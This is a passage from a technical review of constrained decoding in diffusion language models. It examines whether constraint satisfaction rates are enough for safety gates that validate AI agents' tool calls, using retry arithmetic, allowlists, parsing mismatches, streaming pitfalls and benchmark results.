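A strict format could harm reasoning if it leaves no room for it. For example, a schema that puts the answer before the explanation makes a left-to-right model answer before it writes out its reasoning. The mathematics test by Dang and Ermon avoids this problem because its automaton restricts only where symbolic expressions may appear and leaves the rest of the text free. Accuracy with greedy decoding hardly changed, rising by 0.3 points for Dream and falling by 0.4 for LLaDA.

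This is evidence that a constraint can leave reasoning intact when it applies only to marked parts of the text. The evidence doesn't cover schemas that replace the reasoning with a few short fields. Unnecessary strictness can also reduce accuracy. In the DConstrain tests, fixing the order of the fields more than halved DiffusionGemma's accuracy on function calls.

### A comparison that would decide

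None of these papers compares guidance with exact enforcement on the same model and constraints. Plaid would suit such a test because Diffinity already works with it and Plaid's final softmax supplies the scores that joint rounding needs. Researchers could compare unconstrained text with text generated using guidance alone, joint rounding alone, and both together.

The test should include patterns that Plaid's outputs often match by chance. Discarding the invalid outputs would then give faithful samples with a reasonable amount of compute, so the researchers could measure distortion against Plaid's own distribution instead of Llama's. They should also rate the fluency of every output, including those that joint rounding repaired.

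If combining guidance with joint rounding produced text as fluent as guidance alone, there would be little reason to accept guidance's invalid outputs. If joint rounding alone did equally well, the extra computation for guidance would be unnecessary. But if the repaired texts were much worse, a user might do better to discard the invalid outputs and generate new ones.

A simpler way to test the explanation for LLaDA's poor text would be to run the joint sampler instead of DINGO on the same sentence patterns. This would show how much of the damage comes from always choosing the most probable string.

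## Is a high satisfaction rate enough for a safety gate on tool calls?

A misplaced bracket that a reader can overlook often stops software from acting on the text. AI agents act through *tool calls*, short structured texts that name a function and supply its arguments. A developer can put a *gate* between the model and its tools so that the system runs only the calls that pass. A parser reads each call, and a validator compares it with a schema or with an *allowlist* of permitted tools and values.

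Diffinity, the guidance method by Kim and colleagues, meets formal constraints 68 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the type of constraint. Whether that is enough for a safety gate depends on what the gate has to do.

### What the gate has to stop

Inception's *Create a chat completion*, part of the documentation for the commercial diffusion model Mercury 2, includes a sample agent that answers the phone for an invented dental clinic. The agent can look up patients and book, move or cancel appointments. A gate for this agent would have three jobs:

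| Job | A call the gate should stop |
|---|---|
| Check the syntax | A booking without its closing brace |
| Check the tool and its argument values | A booking for a slot that is already taken |
| Check that the call is harmless | A correctly written request to cancel the wrong patient's appointment |

A schema can handle the first job and part of the second, such as checking that the tool exists and that the slot number is an integer. Whether the slot is free depends on a database that changes with every booking, so the booking function in Inception's sample checks availability before changing anything. The third job would require knowing what the caller wanted.

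### Blocking every invalid call

Let $A$ be the set of calls that the validator accepts, and $p(w)$ the probability that the model proposes the call $w$. For a single attempt,

$$P(\text{run } w) = \begin{cases} p(w) & \text{if } w \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the system runs nothing with probability $1 - p(A)$. The exclusion guarantee therefore holds for any generator. The model can write tokens one at a time or compute in vectors, and the developer needs no access to its logits. A gate at the end excludes bad formats as strictly as a perfect mask, provided that the validator is correct and the system treats a crash or timeout in the validator as a rejection.

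A validator can also apply rules that are too complex for an automaton, such as a ban on repeated items in a long list. An ordinary program can check the finished list by recording the items it has read.

The satisfaction rate, $p(A)$, doesn't affect this exclusion guarantee. It determines how often the gate blocks a call, and therefore how often the agent finishes its work. If each call is valid with probability 0.96, independently of the others, a task that needs 20 calls gets through without a blocked call with probability

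$$0.96^{20} \approx 0.44$$

Without a gate, the other 56 percent of these tasks would send at least one invalid call to a tool.

A blocked call can also leave a task half finished. If the clinic's agent cancels an appointment and the gate then blocks the new booking, the patient has no appointment. Inception's sample avoids this problem with a single function for rescheduling. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with realistic tools, found that most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors. This is a correlation, and harder tasks could cause both the errors and the failures.

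### How much retries help

The system can ask the model for another call when the gate blocks one. Diffinity's rate for JSON schemas was 68.4 percent. With three independent attempts, the probability of at least one valid output is

$$1 - (1 - 0.684)^3 \approx 0.97$$

That is still low for a long task. If a task needs 20 calls and each gets three attempts, the probability that all 20 succeed is about 0.53. With a satisfaction rate of 96 percent, one retry per call raises that probability from 0.44 to 0.97.

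These calculations assume that every call is equally hard and that attempts are independent. In practice, some requests are much harder than others. If 68.4 percent of requests always produced a valid call and the rest never did, the average rate would be the same, but retries would not raise it. In the Diffinity tests, six of the 70 schemas had no valid output in ten attempts. If Diffinity can't satisfy those six, retries can't raise the average above 64 in 70, or about 91 percent.

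More long tasks finish when failures are concentrated in a few tasks. If 4 percent of tasks always fail and the rest never do, 96 percent of 20-call tasks finish without a blocked call, compared with 44 percent if every call has an independent 4 percent chance of failing.

A retry also helps only if the model can produce a different call. A masked diffusion model that always takes the most probable tokens will repeat the same invalid call if the prompt stays the same. Diffinity starts from new random vectors each time, so its output can differ, but it may still tend to fail on the same schema.

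Adding the error message to the prompt might help, but the evidence for diffusion models isn't encouraging. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four diffusion models on simulated household tasks and similar problems. They repeated the same action three or more times in a row much more often than autoregressive models did. In one case, a model looking for a pan went to the same cabinet a third time after receiving a message that its second attempt had done nothing. These loops involved valid but useless actions, so they don't show directly how the models would respond to a format error.

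### Enforcing the rules inside the generator

Exact enforcement during generation makes retries for format errors unnecessary. With retries, a model that succeeds 68.4 percent of the time and is limited to three attempts needs about 1.4 attempts per call on average. The joint sampler by Dang and Ermon added only 4 percent to generation time in their function-calling test. Delays matter most in conversation, and Inception notes that callers can hear every extra 100 milliseconds.

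Enforcement also removes the temptation to repair broken calls by guessing. Another of Inception's samples, a small coding agent, replaces arguments it can't parse with an empty set and runs the tool anyway. Both of its tools require a file path, so the program would fail. But if a tool deletes old records and its date limit is optional, a call with garbled arguments could delete every record.

Lu and colleagues tested three simple repairs on 100 tool-call outputs from the diffusion models. One cut off repeated text at the end, another extracted the first complete bracketed expression, and the third corrected a common mistake in Python syntax. With all three repairs, 21 outputs could be parsed, but only 14 were correct. The other seven had errors such as a wrong function name or argument value. A third of the calls that a syntax check would have accepted were therefore wrong, so rejecting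 the malformed calls would have been safer than repairing them.

A developer can also compile an allowlist into the constraint. If the automaton accepts only three tool names and two temperature units, the model can't produce any others. But this can hide requests that no permitted call fits. If a caller asks the clinic for a refund and the constraint forces the agent to book or cancel, the agent might cancel an appointment. With an ordinary validator, the model could propose a refund, and the gate would block it and record the mismatch.

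The constraint should therefore include a way to decline. By default, Mercury 2 chooses between text and a tool call, but a developer can require a call. Requiring one is safe only if some permitted call is harmless for every request.

### Faults that enforcement and validation share

Neither a constraint nor a validator protects the system if the schema allows calls that the policy forbids. In Inception's coding example, the description of the file-reading tool gives a path inside the project folder as an example, but the schema accepts any string. If the policy is that the agent may read only project files, a call for a different file can satisfy the schema and still break the policy. This does no harm in the sample, which uses an invented file system. A real system could list the permitted paths in the schema or limit the tool's own access rights.

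The gate and the tool sometimes read the same text differently. JSON allows integers of any length, but some programs store every number in a format that is exact only up to about 16 digits. If a payment call contains the account number 9007199254740993, the gate may read it exactly while the tool rounds it to 9007199254740992. The gate then approves a payment to one account, but the tool sends it to another. A system can prevent this by parsing the call once and passing the parsed values to the tool, or by storing account numbers as strings.

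A gate can also act too late if a program runs a tool call before the text is finished. Mercury 2 has a display mode that sends the whole text after each denoising step, so users can watch the model refine it. An early version might contain a call to cancel appointment 12, and the final version a call to cancel appointment 21. A program that runs the first version it can parse would cancel appointment 12. This mode can also show users a banned word that the finished text doesn't contain.

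Ordinary streaming is safer, but it can still split a call across blocks. SGLang, a program for serving language models, sends DiffusionGemma's output one finished block at a time, and a long call can continue into the next block. The gate therefore has to wait for the end of the call before it approves anything.

Some faults affect only one of the two methods. Tests of masking engines have found cases where an engine accepts a schema without fully enforcing it. A separate validator would catch the resulting errors if it uses its own code to interpret the schema, but it could have the same fault if it shares the engine's code.

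### How well diffusion models write tool calls

Lu and colleagues also tested tool calls on 758 examples from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. They compared the four diffusion models with two autoregressive models of about the same size. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks. The overall score also includes tests of whether a model recognizes when it should call a tool.

| Model | Type | Single-turn, non-live | Single-turn, live | Multi-turn | Overall |
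|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | Autoregressive | 87.5 | 78.0 | 12.5 | 57.8 |
| Ministral-8B | Autoregressive | 49.8 | 60.0 | 4.0 | 39.5 |
| dLLM-Var | Diffusion | 35.0 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| LLaDA | Diffusion | 23.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | Diffusion | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Dream | Diffusion | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 13.6 |

No diffusion model completed any multi-turn task. Fast-dLLM v2's overall score overstates its ability. The model scored 99 percent on requests that need no tool because the benchmark counted many of its incorrect calls as decisions not to call a tool.

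Most errors in both groups were broken formats or wrong arguments. Three of the diffusion models were especially likely to break the format, while LLaDA more often left out arguments or their values. In one example, Fast-dLLM v2 chose the right music function and song but put stray punctuation between the argument's name and its value.

All four models work with discrete tokens, so their scores don't measure continuous diffusion models, for which there seem to be no published tool-call results. The errors also can't come from converting continuous representations into tokens, which Lu and colleagues partly blame for such errors. Factorized prediction is a more plausible cause. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that it can produce conflicting grammar.

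The scores also depend heavily on how the models are run. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Dream succeeded on 1.5 percent of the live tasks and LLaDA on 11.6 percent. In Dang and Ermon's tests, using Python format without enforcement, Dream reached 22.4 percent and LLaDA 50.3 percent. The two groups used different prompts and samples of the benchmark, and Lu and colleagues ran both models with software that speeds up decoding. When Lu and colleagues tried newer decoding techniques, Dream's score on the live tasks rose to as much as 34.3 percent and Fast-dLLM v2's to 30.7 percent. A satisfaction rate measured with one configuration may therefore not hold after the decoder changes.

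Dang and Ermon measure valid formatting separately from correct answers. Without enforcement, 86.7 percent of Dream's JSON calls on the live tasks followed the schema under greedy decoding, and 31.2 percent did when Dream sampled its tokens at random. Even at the higher rate, 20 independent calls would all be valid only about 6 percent of the time.

Newer diffusion models do better. DiffusionGemma, which Google adapted from its autoregressive Gemma 4, scored 56.2 percent on Tau2, a test of agents that use tools while talking to a user, compared with 68.2 percent for Gemma 4. Both scores are Google's own, from the model card *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*. They suggest that diffusion models can now handle multi-turn tool use, though not as well as a comparable autoregressive model. The scores don't show how many of the failures were format errors.

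### What the documentation promises

Inception comes close to promising exact enforcement for Mercury 2. A developer can supply a JSON schema to "enforce structured data output", and a setting called "strict", which Inception recommends "for best results", is supposed to force tool calls to follow their schemas. But the documentation on these features doesn't describe how the enforcement works, which schema features it covers or what happens when it fails. It also contains no explicit guarantee, like OpenAI's, that responses will always follow the schema. A developer should treat Mercury's output as likely to be valid and still check it.

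DiffusionGemma's model card lists "native support for structured tool use", which means that Google designed the model to write tool calls, but this doesn't guarantee the format of those calls. Google's developer page also calls the model "experimental". By contrast, Google's *Structured outputs* says that developers can configure responses from Google-hosted Gemini models to adhere to a JSON schema.

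DiffusionGemma's weights are public, so enforcement depends on the software that runs the model. The main options handle a request for structured output differently:

- SGLang rejects a request that includes a schema or grammar and returns an error.
- The program mistral.rs, according to *Block-diffusion models* in its documentation, supports the model's own tool-call format but doesn't enforce a grammar during denoising. Schemas, and settings that require a tool call, therefore have no binding effect.
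- vLLM can extract tool calls from the finished text, as vLLM's *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it* shows. In *Community Docker adds support for DiffusionGemma*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a vLLM contributor warned that structured outputs often caused crashes and that streaming exposed many bugs in the tool-call parser. Later versions may have fixed these problems.

SGLang's refusal is the safest of these because it can't go unnoticed. An application that relied on enforcement elsewhere could keep running on mistral.rs without it. A validator outside the model would protect the application in both cases.

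These limitations come from the serving software. DConstrain, the research system by Cao and colleagues, has already enforced schemas exactly on DiffusionGemma.

### Valid calls that do harm

Enforcing a constraint exactly doesn't make a tool call harmless. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon acknowledge that someone could misuse their method to generate "syntactically valid but malicious tool calls or database queries".

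Better formatting can increase the number of harmful calls that run, because format errors block some of them by accident. Suppose one proposed call in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful calls are malformed as often as any others. At Dream's sampled rate of 31.2 percent, a gate that checks only the format would let through about three harmful calls for every 10,000 proposals. With exact enforcement, it would let through all ten. The proportion of harmful calls among those that run would be the same, but the agent would complete more actions of every kind.

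A valid call can also be wrong without any malicious intent. With exact enforcement, all of Dream's greedy JSON calls on the live BFCL tasks followed their schemas, but 28.5 percent were incorrect. In a real application, some of those errors might be harmless, such as a search for the wrong song, but others could cancel an appointment or pay the wrong person.

Developers can turn some questions about harm into exact rules. The clinic's system could identify the patient through a verified login and let the agent cancel only that patient's appointments, however it writes the call. A payment service could limit the amount and the recipients. Such rules belong in the tool or its access rights as well as in the gate, so that a mistake in the parser can't bypass them.

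Whether the patient really wants to cancel is a matter of judgment. A classifier could estimate this from the conversation, but it would make mistakes. If it caught 99 percent of harmful calls and its errors were independent, it would have about a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of 100 harmful calls. For an action that is hard to undo, the system can instead show the patient the exact appointment and ask for confirmation before running the call.
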